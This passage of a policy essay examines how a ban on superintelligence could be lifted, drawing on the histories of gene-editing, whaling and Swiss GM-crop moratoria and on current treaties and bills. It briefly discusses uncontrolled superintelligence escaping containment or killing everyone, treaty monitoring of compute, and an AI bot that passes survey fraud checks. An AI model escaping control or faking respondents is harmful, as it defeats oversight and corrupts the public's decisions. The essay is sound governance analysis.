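Any vote would follow an expensive campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute has announced its own multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Spending limits and disclosure rules can reduce the influence of money on the result, as they do in some countries' elections.

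AI adds a less visible form of persuasion. In a 2025 paper in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models changed people's minds, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Opponents can answer an advertisement because it is public, but many voters would ask a chatbot about the application in private, and the applicant might own the chatbot. Before the vote, a regulator would need outside testers to put thousands of voters' questions to each major model and publish the replies.

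AI can also corrupt polls directly. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that answers online surveys as if it were a person. He reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or fake respondents. The AI Policy Institute relied on opt-in web panels and similar checks. Its results are probably sound, since few people had a reason to fake them, but a company waiting for permission to build superintelligence would have a very strong reason to fake a poll. Surveys used to decide whether to lift the prohibition should therefore recruit people by post from official address lists and confirm that each respondent is a real person.

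Catching fake respondents is easier than telling whether real ones have been misled. One partial test is to give a few hundred randomly chosen people a balanced briefing, with time to question experts from both sides, and then ask them the same question as everyone else. If 70% of the public said yes but only 45% of the briefed group did, the regulator would have good reason to think the campaign had produced the difference, and to postpone the vote.

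## How paired conditions worked for gene editing, whaling and modified crops

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog doubted that any technology had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The reader also predicted that the rule would hold back visible AI work "more or less forever", until a secret military project or progress in China showed that somebody had ignored it. We can test both claims against several earlier restraints that scientists and governments tied to scientific findings and to public or political assent.

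Three of these restraints still hold: those on heritable gene editing, commercial whaling and genetically modified (GM) crops in Switzerland. All have lasted far longer than the pause that scientists placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and mostly lifted the next year.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable, or germline, editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The 12 members of the organising committee wrote the closest precedent for the Statement. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), they thought it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until:

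1. researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, and
2. there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The second condition applies to each use separately, so a society could accept gene editing to prevent a fatal disease and still reject it for increasing height. The Statement's public condition, by contrast, covers superintelligence as a whole.

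The committee didn't say who would decide whether either condition had been met. It left regulation to each nation and asked the academies to set up an international forum for further discussion. BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) reported that the organisers also put off outlining safety standards or a timeline.

Three years later the biophysicist He Jiankui went ahead on his own judgement. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that he had edited embryos in Shenzhen and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep him from infecting his children. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising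 medicine illegally.

The second summit's committee condemned the experiment. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists its faults as weak medical grounds, a poor study design, secrecy and failure to protect the people involved, but doesn't include the lack of societal consensus. In the same document, the committee replaced the consensus condition with "attention to societal effects", predicted that public acceptance would vary from place to place, and said it was time to define a pathway towards clinical trials.

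Five of that committee's 14 members had also written the 2015 text. Four of their former colleagues, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, wanted stricter limits. In March 2019, in the journal Nature, they and 14 others called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice and consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and if its own authorities found that the use was justified and that its society broadly agreed.

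Other expert bodies reworded the societal condition as well:

| Year | Who | What they asked of society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First summit's committee | Broad consensus on the proposed use |
| 2017 | A committee of the US National Academies | Continuing public input as experts reassess benefits and risks |
| 2018 | Second summit's committee | "Attention to societal effects" |
| 2019 | Lander and 17 colleagues | Broad consensus in the country that wants to proceed |
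| 2020 | A commission of the US academies and the Royal Society | Extensive dialogue before a country decides |
| 2023 | Third summit's committee | Continued public discussion of whether to use the technology at all |

The change from consensus to dialogue matters a great deal because a country can always hold a dialogue, even if it fails to reach a consensus. Experts wrote these documents and had the power to weaken the condition of public buy-in, which they mostly did.

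Nobody explained how to measure a societal consensus on gene editing, and a worldwide one on anything to do with embryos seems hopeless. But agreement on a single use may be possible. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, published in 2020, a median of 70% accepted changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, while a median of 14% accepted it to make a baby more intelligent.

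The safety condition is still unmet. The third summit's committee said so in 2023 and called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing. In the United States, Congress has blocked it since December 2015 by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications.

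Preventive, a company that studies embryo editing, nevertheless announced about $30 million in funding in 2025, and its backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman. The company says it will not go further unless research shows the method is safe, a commitment that leaves out public buy-in.

### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Under its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission was to keep the decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

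Those terms cover only science, but the voting rules added a political condition. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. With 88 members voting, 23 could keep the limit at zero whatever the scientists advised. Politics also helped start the moratorium. The California Coastal Commission (2010) attributes the 1982 decision to a worldwide campaign that grew out of public anger in the 1970s. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a halt for every stock.

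By 1992 the Scientific Committee had agreed on a method for setting safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. The method needs only records of past catches and periodic counts of living whales, with their margins of error. It allows no hunting of a stock estimated at below 54% of its original size. The committee chose it from five candidates by simulating a century of whaling under each. In some runs the counts were too high, and in others whalers had under-reported their catches or the environment was getting worse.

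In 1993 the governments declined to adopt the method. Philip Hammond, the committee's chairman, resigned and asked in his letter what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice that way. A year later the governments accepted the method in principle but wouldn't use it until they also agreed on an inspection system. The International Whaling Commission's report for 1997–98 records that the zero limits set in 1982 "remained unchanged". Talks about inspection broke down in 2006, and the zero limits are still in place today.

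There was good reason to require inspection. A safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if whalers lie about their catches, and in the early 1990s Russian biologists revealed that Soviet fleets had hidden the killing of nearly 180,000 whales. But several governments, including Australia's, opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so better science could not have persuaded them to lift the ban. The ban stayed even for some stocks where the scientific question was largely settled, because governments disagreed about its purpose.

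The countries that wanted to hunt mostly found lawful ways around the rule. Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision, so the decision did not bind it, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its main Antarctic programme did not qualify, but Japan began a new one there the following year. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the Commission the next year and now hunts in its own waters. Japan says it bases its catch limits on the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission never put into effect.

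Even so, the moratorium did a lot of good. Whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Since 1988 the commercial and "scientific" hunts together have seldom taken more than about 2,000 a year.

### Modified crops in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006), the official result, records 1,125,835 votes in favour and 896,482 against, with majorities for the ban in every canton. The votes in favour made up 55.7% of the total but came from only 23% of eligible voters. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, the government and the business associations had campaigned against the ban.

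Formally, the Swiss ban had a fixed term and no conditions for lifting it. But its supporters had argued that it would give scientists time to fill gaps in their knowledge, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). The ban exempted research, including field trials. Within weeks of the vote, the government commissioned a national research programme, NFP 59. In 2010 parliament extended the ban to 2013, chiefly to wait for the programme's results.

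The programme's final synthesis, NFP 59's *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012), drew on 30 projects with a budget of 12 million francs. The government added 3 million francs to guard the field trials after vandals damaged one near Zurich in June 2008. The researchers found no environmental risks specific to GM plants. They ran no projects on long-term health effects and relied instead on a review of studies from around the world.

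These findings changed very little. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* reports that in February 2012, six months before the programme published its results, 121 of the 200 members of the lower house backed a motion to extend the ban to 2017. Greenpeace objected afterwards that the health studies were too short and often paid for by industry, and that large-scale farming would have different effects from tests on small plots. A member of the farmers' union committee said that GM crops would have to make ecological, agricultural and economic sense, and that so far they did none of these. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists* reports that the scientists also saw almost no benefit for Swiss farmers at the time.

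Parliament has now extended the ban five times:

| Decided | Ban lasts until | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Waiting for the research programme |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public rejection, and Switzerland's image as a GM-free producer |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 2025 | The same, and too little data on newer methods of gene editing |
| 2025 | December 2030 | Time to write a law for the newer methods |

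The Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes*, which explains the fourth extension of the ban on GM crops, shows how a ban can help to prolong itself. Switzerland needed rules for growing GM and ordinary crops side by side before it could end the ban. Parliament rejected the government's draft rules in 2017 and also dropped an instruction for the government to write the detailed regulations. By 2020 the government was citing the lack of such rules as one of the problems.

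The 2012 findings concerned older GM plants. CRISPR, a much more precise tool for editing genes, had since become common. The government considered the data on plants made with it insufficient, so the scientific question was open again.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) reports that 80% of the 116 organisations and authorities that took part in the consultation on the fourth extension of the ban were in favour, including all 25 cantons that replied. The federal committee of experts on biosafety was against. The Swiss academies of science took no side because they thought the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. They were right, although in 2005 the ban's supporters had defended it partly as a chance to do the science.

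Voters decided the question of public assent once, and parliament has decided it ever since. Any group could have forced another popular vote on an extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but nobody did. The majorities in parliament have been large. bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports a vote of 153 to 42 in the lower house in 2025, and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against the extension.

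Apart from the vandals, hardly anyone seems to have broken the rules. Botanists found GM oilseed rape growing wild along railway lines and at the port of Basel, probably from spilled grain. The ban never covered imported food, and *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the biosafety committee SECB, lists one type of GM soya and three of GM maize that Switzerland has authorised.

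Bruno Studer, a professor of plant breeding, writes in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that the debate has also shifted since the 1990s, from mainly risks to health and nature to patents, the power of large companies and consumers' freedom to choose. Studer wants looser rules, like those the European Union introduced in June 2026 for plants whose changes could have arisen naturally. The Swiss government's own draft law, BAFU's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025), published in March 2025, might eventually exempt some edited plants from the ban.

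### A prohibition that did end

The reader's objection fits these three cases well, but it is not true of every technology. British law used to forbid doctors from starting a pregnancy with an embryo that contained mitochondria from a donor. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which mothers pass on. Faults in that DNA can kill a child. Parliament could lift the prohibition by passing regulations.

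An expert panel reviewed the safety of the technique three times between 2011 and 2014 and found no evidence that it was unsafe. The fertility regulator consulted the public and reported broad support. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. After a fourth scientific review, the regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight babies.

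Both kinds of approval were in place before any British clinic used the technique. It helped that everyone knew who would judge what, and that Parliament was voting on one narrow use for families with a terrible disease. Even so, an American doctor didn't wait, and in 2016 he announced the birth of a boy after using a version of the technique in Mexico.

### How far the lesson carries

The whaling and Swiss cases should worry signatories who expect the prohibition on superintelligence to end one day. In both, scientists largely answered the question they were asked, but the ban stayed because a political majority, or a large enough minority, still wanted it. People who think the public should have a veto may be quite happy with that. Those who signed because they expected strong evidence of safety to lead to the ban being lifted can't count on that. If the Swiss debate is a guide, after a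 convincing safety case people would argue instead about who owns the superintelligence and who profits from it.

In the gene-editing case, experts wrote the societal condition, and experts later softened it without asking the public. AI scientists might well soften "strong public buy-in" in the same way if they controlled the wording and thought the condition of scientific consensus had been met.

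However, these bans required people to give up little. The Swiss government observed in 2009 that neither farmers nor consumers had any urgent need for GM food. Few people eat whale meat, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Superintelligence is likely to be worth far more to whoever builds it, so the pressure to lift or break a ban would be much stronger. The fact that these moratoriums lasted a long time is therefore weak evidence that a prohibition on superintelligence would last.

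The reader's second prediction, that somebody would go ahead anyway, was right for gene editing and in a sense for whaling. The rules survived because each breach did limited damage. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and perhaps their descendants, and a whale stock can recover from some illegal hunting. One uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone, including the people who would enforce the prohibition.

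There has been one known violation of the germline norm in the 11 years since the first summit. If developers broke a ban on superintelligence at random and at the same average rate, the chance of at least one violation in a decade would be

1 − e^(−10/11) ≈ 0.60.

One event is weak evidence for a rate of violations, and editing embryos is easier to hide than training the strongest AI models. He Jiankui needed a laboratory, a few colleagues and some willing couples. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which governments can find from their power use and chip purchases. That should make violations rarer, unless better methods let people train such systems with much less hardware. But a prohibition on superintelligence that tolerated a few violations, as the whaling moratorium does, would not be good enough.

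Research is also harder to exempt from a ban on superintelligence than from a ban on GM crops. The Swiss could test GM wheat on a guarded plot while the ban on commercial planting continued, although *Bleak Prospects for Research in GMP in Switzerland* (2017) argues that overprotective rules hampered even this research. If a field trial went wrong, someone could burn the plants. Greenpeace complained that small plots reveal little about large-scale farming. That was debatable for wheat, but the argument is much stronger for AI, because a weaker system in a sealed test may lack the abilities that would let a stronger one escape.

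The whaling scientists' method allows for early mistakes because each new count of whales corrects the catch limit. If nobody counts the whales for long enough, the limit shrinks towards zero. A regulator could copy this second safeguard by making permission to develop AI lapse whenever outside testing stops. But correcting mistakes through new counts depends on whale numbers falling slowly enough for people to notice, and the makers of a superintelligence might not have that much time.

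## Who would declare the conditions met, and what could go wrong

The Statement does not specify who would announce the end of the prohibition on superintelligence. Several people have since proposed institutions or bills that could fill this gap, but none of these proposals makes lifting a ban depend on both scientific consensus and public buy-in.

### The designs on offer

Tegmark's proposal is the simplest. In the debate that Shapira transcribes, he asks for an "FDA for AI", with independent experts ruling on each developer's safety case. At the real Food and Drug Administration, outside experts only advise, and the agency's staff decide. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers rejected the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. A law that copied the FDA closely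 would let officials lift the prohibition against the scientists' advice.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer their draft treaty as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice. An Executive Council would run it, and its first members, the United States and China, would both have to agree before it could act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times that many, so the ban is much broader than one on superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. A technical body would monitor smaller runs and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either government.

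The treaty has no article on ending the ban. It has "unlimited duration", and only the Council can amend it, so two governments that rule about a fifth of humanity would decide for everyone. Other member countries could propose amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. In the main text of the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions: several years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open and don't list public support as a condition.

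On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. A draft from the day before, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes the Statement among its findings but sets different conditions for ending the moratorium. Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products, share the gains with workers and protect people living near data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

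Scientific agreement plays no part in this bill, but the public has a small role. The laws the bill requires must let affected communities approve or reject each later data centre. This is the closest any of these designs comes to public buy-in, though those communities would have no say over what a company trains there.

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, so it omits both of the Statement's conditions. Its separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. Roll Call reports that companies would then submit plans before developing a system and need the department's approval before releasing it. A board of experts would advise the department.

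By December 2026 Congress also had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. These proposals regulate models one at a time, so nobody would announce the end of a general ban.

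| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's regulator | Independent experts | The developer's quantitative safety case | The experts |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | The treaty text names none | Either country |
| Data-centre moratorium | Congress and the president | New laws with the required contents | Either house, or the president unless two-thirds of both houses override the veto |
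| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Nobody, unless Congress repeals the ban | None | The same people, by refusing to repeal it |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | A new federal department | Safety rules in force, then a review of each system | The department |
| The three bills of December 2026 | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluations of each model | The regulator |

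Congress can repeal any American law, including a permanent ban, and it can ignore conditions that an earlier Congress wrote. It could, for example, end the data-centre moratorium without protecting any workers. The wording of an exit clause matters mainly because it determines what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the data-centre bill, the moratorium stays in place unless Congress acts, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually prevent that by filibuster. If a law instead let an agency lift the ban after making certain findings, the agency's decision would stand unless Congress acted. Legislators should therefore insist on a vote in Congress if they mostly fear lifting the ban too early, and leave the decision to an agency if they mostly fear deadlock.

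### One authorised builder

Ball's objection that a ban would create a monopoly applies to whoever holds the power to make exceptions. He thought the one group allowed to do the research might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind". He told Tegmark that his worst case resembles the Middle Ages, with a few people controlling a tool of violence, a middle class living off its legal privileges, and a large underclass having very little practical say. He thinks licensing would make this substantially more likely.

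Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. On thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that Krishnan had also said he did not expect even human-level AI soon. On that view, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for now.

Several people answered that Ball had imagined an unusually bad version of the policy. Scott Alexander questioned Ball's assumptions about how governments would carry it out. Simeon Campos argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that there were much better trade-offs between centralisation and safety than the one Ball described. Mowshowitz denied that the only options were to build superintelligence as soon as possible or to create a world body with unchecked power. He thought people should be free to oppose the first without being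 told they had endorsed the second.

Campos is right about many bans. In 1995, for example, countries agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, without licensing anyone to perfect them. But that ban has no conditions for lifting it, so nobody has to decide when blinding lasers have become acceptable. Drug regulation supports his view better, since many companies run trials and none has a monopoly on research.

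AI might not work like drug development, because the prize for finishing first could be much larger. A drug company that finishes first gets a patent for some years, while a developer that first builds an obedient superintelligence might gain enough power to stop everyone else from building one.

That danger exists without a ban too. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course perhaps one to ten people, at a private company with little public oversight, would control the first superintelligence. They concede that a government could abuse some of the powers in their treaty, such as tracking researchers and monitoring chips, but they expect that narrow legal authority, shared international control and openness would limit the abuse.

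On balance, they have the better argument while the ban holds, because nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with. Ball's objection is stronger when the ban ends. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest as a condition for lifting restrictions is fairly close to the cartel he warned about, and their treaty has no rules on who would own or command what the project built.

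A regulator could reduce the danger by licensing several rival teams and forbidding each to use its system unless the others agree. But every extra team would add a chance of accident or theft, so the regulator could not license very many. People voting on whether to lift the ban should know how many teams there will be and who will give them orders.

### "Never" and "until"

Ball's fear of monopoly helps explain why he said "never" would have troubled him less than "until proven safe". Under a permanent ban, no government needs to authorise a group to collect evidence of safety. Kokotajlo saw the provision for lifting the ban as a concession, but Ball thought it implied a privileged group of builders.

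But the remark fits badly with his other arguments. If a legal definition bans useful systems by mistake, as he warned it would, the mistake does more harm when the ban is permanent. A permanent ban also needs strong enforcement. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their new department would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Reason reports that the bill would also forbid anyone to possess or fund a banned system, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. All of this adds to the power of the state, which Ball says he wants to avoid.

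Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have criticised "never" too, in different words, despite Ball's claim that he would not. Ball may instead have taken "never" as a moral opinion and "until" as a policy. He had just granted that the comparison with abolishing slavery made some sense, and a policy analyst can leave other people's moral opinions unchallenged. If so, his silence about an open letter would not have meant that he supported a law.

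Other critics prefer a temporary ban to a permanent one. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a pause, possibly for years, while people develop better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Some supporters of the permanent ban also seem to have a shorter one in mind. According to Cappelletti, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, told reporters that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

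By November, Casar had moved towards a ban that could be lifted. In an interview that Reason cites, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The bill would apply until people had better control of the situation, and he thought some Republicans might support it.

In the United States, a conditional ban could easily outlast a permanent one. A new majority in Congress, with a willing president, could repeal the Sanders–Casar ban without consulting any scientists. But if voters and officials had come to accept that the prohibition could end only after an expert finding and a public vote, a politician who ignored both would at least be breaking a known rule.

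### A ban that nobody can lift

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The commission has never made that finding, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Unlike the Statement, California set a clear condition and named who would judge it. But the commission can't meet the condition itself, because only the federal government can approve a disposal method.

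The consensus condition could remain unmet in the same way if nobody had both the duty and the money to do the research. An AI company that wants permission to build would have some reason to pay for it. But if the law let any rival use the results, each company might wait for another to pay. A levy on all developers could fund the work, and a regulator that turned down an application could publish what evidence was still missing.

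The data-centre bill's broader problem is that it bundles so many demands together. The laws required to lift the moratorium must prevent job losses from AI, share its wealth, keep electricity bills down, protect the climate, end subsidies and create union jobs. A senator who wanted federal safety reviews but disliked the union rules would have to vote for both or keep the moratorium. Sanders may regard that as useful leverage, but it is a very poor way to decide whether AI has become safe, since the moratorium could continue for years over an unrelated dispute about wages.

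Earlier bans survived long deadlocks, but a deadlock over superintelligence may be less stable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The proposed treaty requires no monitoring of training runs below 10^22 FLOP. It would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well as large training runs, and allow the limits to be tightened as methods improve. If the research continued in secret, governments that couldn't agree to lift the ban would gradually lose the ability to enforce it. Scheduled review dates would help with their disagreement, but they wouldn't stop secret research from weakening enforcement.

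### Lifting it too soon

In 2003 Congress set two conditions for importing cheaper prescription drugs from Canada and made the health secretary the judge of both. The secretary had to certify that the imports would pose no extra risk to public health and would save American consumers a significant amount. No secretary did so for 17 years. Alex Azar, health secretary under Donald Trump, dismissed the idea as a gimmick in 2018 but signed the certification in September 2020, six weeks before a presidential election in which Trump was campaigning on drug prices.

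Azar may have been right to sign, but the evidence had changed much less than the politics. A president who badly wanted superintelligence could put the same pressure on whoever decides whether the conditions are met. According to Roll Call, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Even honest officials become more likely to make a mistake if developers keep asking. Suppose a regulator has a 3% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe project each time, and a developer applies once a year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 years is

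1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46.

With one application every five years, it falls to about 11%. The 46% figure is too high, because mistakes would not be independent when the same judges saw much of the same evidence again. But a company would learn from each refusal how to write a more persuasive safety case, whether or not its system had become safer. The regulator could require new experimental results before it accepted a second application.

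Several bodies should have to agree before a project goes ahead, because a wrong approval is much harder to undo than a wrong refusal. An expert panel could first report on the project's safety case, and a national vote could follow. Congress would then have to pass a law permitting only that project.

The law should require Congress to approve lifting the ban, because a right to object would be weak. Congress can overturn an agency's decision only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the president may be the person who wanted the ban lifted. Requiring approval makes deadlock more likely. That risk seems worth accepting for a project that could kill everyone, although patients waiting for a cure could reasonably disagree.

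### Judges with an interest

Tegmark would exclude experts who have a financial stake in an AI company, but that rule doesn't cover a government that wants superintelligence for its army or its economy. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would judge whether the conditions have been met. Each would watch the other closely, which would help prevent either from cheating. But no third country has a vote, so there is little protection if both decide that a joint project would suit them.

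An independent American regulator might not stay independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose reactor limits Tegmark uses as one of his models. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of several other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. If a president wanted the prohibition lifted, an expert he could dismiss would have a reason to find the evidence convincing.

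An agency's funding can influence it even if its staff own no shares in the companies it regulates. Fees from drug companies pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 to speed up reviews, which has benefited patients, but they also give the agency a reason to keep the industry satisfied. A general tax on computing would be a safer way to fund an AI regulator than a fee for each application, because the regulator's income would not depend on how many companies applied.

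Publishing the expert vote before officials decide would also help, because everyone would know if the officials overruled it. The aducanumab decision became a scandal partly because the advisers had voted in public. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, sharply restricted coverage of the drug, few patients took it, and the company abandoned it in 2024. These later checks worked because an unpopular drug can fail to sell even after it is approved. After a wrong decision on superintelligence, there might be no later chance for anyone else to refuse, so the panel's rejection ought to be binding.

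Ordinary courts would have some power too. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If Congress copied the phrase "broad scientific consensus" into a statute without defining it, a company whose application was rejected could sue, and a few judges with no training in AI might decide how broad the consensus must be.

### Someone goes ahead anyway

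A ban by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* rejects a moratorium largely because China is not slowing down. Ball also sees a large downside to slowing down alone, but he told Shapira that losing the race to China is not his worst fear.

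Tegmark replies that there are two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country can win with powerful tools it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he calls a "suicide race". He argues that China's leaders value control above almost everything, so they would never let a company build something that might overthrow them.

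Tegmark supports this with a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up running China. Tegmark says China issued its first AI regulations within a month. But China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it had published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May. The final rules on generative AI came out in July, but they dealt mostly with what chatbots may say.

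Tegmark's argument about incentives doesn't depend on the story. Its weakness is that it applies only to a superintelligence that China's leaders believe they can't control. If their engineers assured them that it would obey, their desire for control would become a reason to build it, and the engineers might be wrong. The same is true in Washington. The two governments would therefore have to agree on how great the danger is, which is one reason to want scientists from both countries on the panel that judges a safety case.

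The United States and China have already cooperated a little. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tristan Harris, a signatory whom thezvi quotes, sees this as proof that the two countries can agree once both recognise that their existence is at stake. But it was a statement of principle with no inspectors, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a treaty as intrusive as MIRI's. In September 2026, Trump renewed his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI the same week Xi visited Washington.

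The treaty would rely on tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Countries could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious building, but the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. Since the United States and China are its first members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this part on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Copying that rule exactly would not help a council of two, which would need some neutral members first.

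The draft does give a suspicious country other options. Both governments would keep spying on each other, and whistleblowers would have a right to protection. A country with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facility. It wouldn't need the Council's permission first. Scher and colleagues argue that states would do this anyway, and that writing the rules down makes abuse less likely. That may be true, but the rules would also give a government that misread its intelligence a legal argument for attacking a nuclear power.

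A false alarm about a secret project could also end the ban, and scientists and the public would have little say in a decision driven by fear. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The United States faced a similar choice in the 1940s. It built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would get one first, but the German army had given up on a wartime bomb by 1942. American investigators found convincing evidence of this in late 1944, yet work on the American bomb continued.

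A country that left the treaty openly would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, so these requirements would work only if the other members were willing to enforce them.

### Preparing for harm instead of banning the machine

Some critics would rather prepare society for dangerous AI than decide when to allow it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will need time to change how they work, and that this will affect how fast AI changes society more than the technology does. They want to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected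 defence against AI's dangers.

Ball's approach to biological weapons is an example of resilience. He thinks software is very hard to regulate directly, so he would put checks on the physical steps in a plan. A terrorist with a recipe for a virus still needs somebody to produce the DNA, and Ball worked in government on rules that would make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Such a rule works regardless of which AI model wrote the recipe, and it doesn't require a definition of superintelligence.

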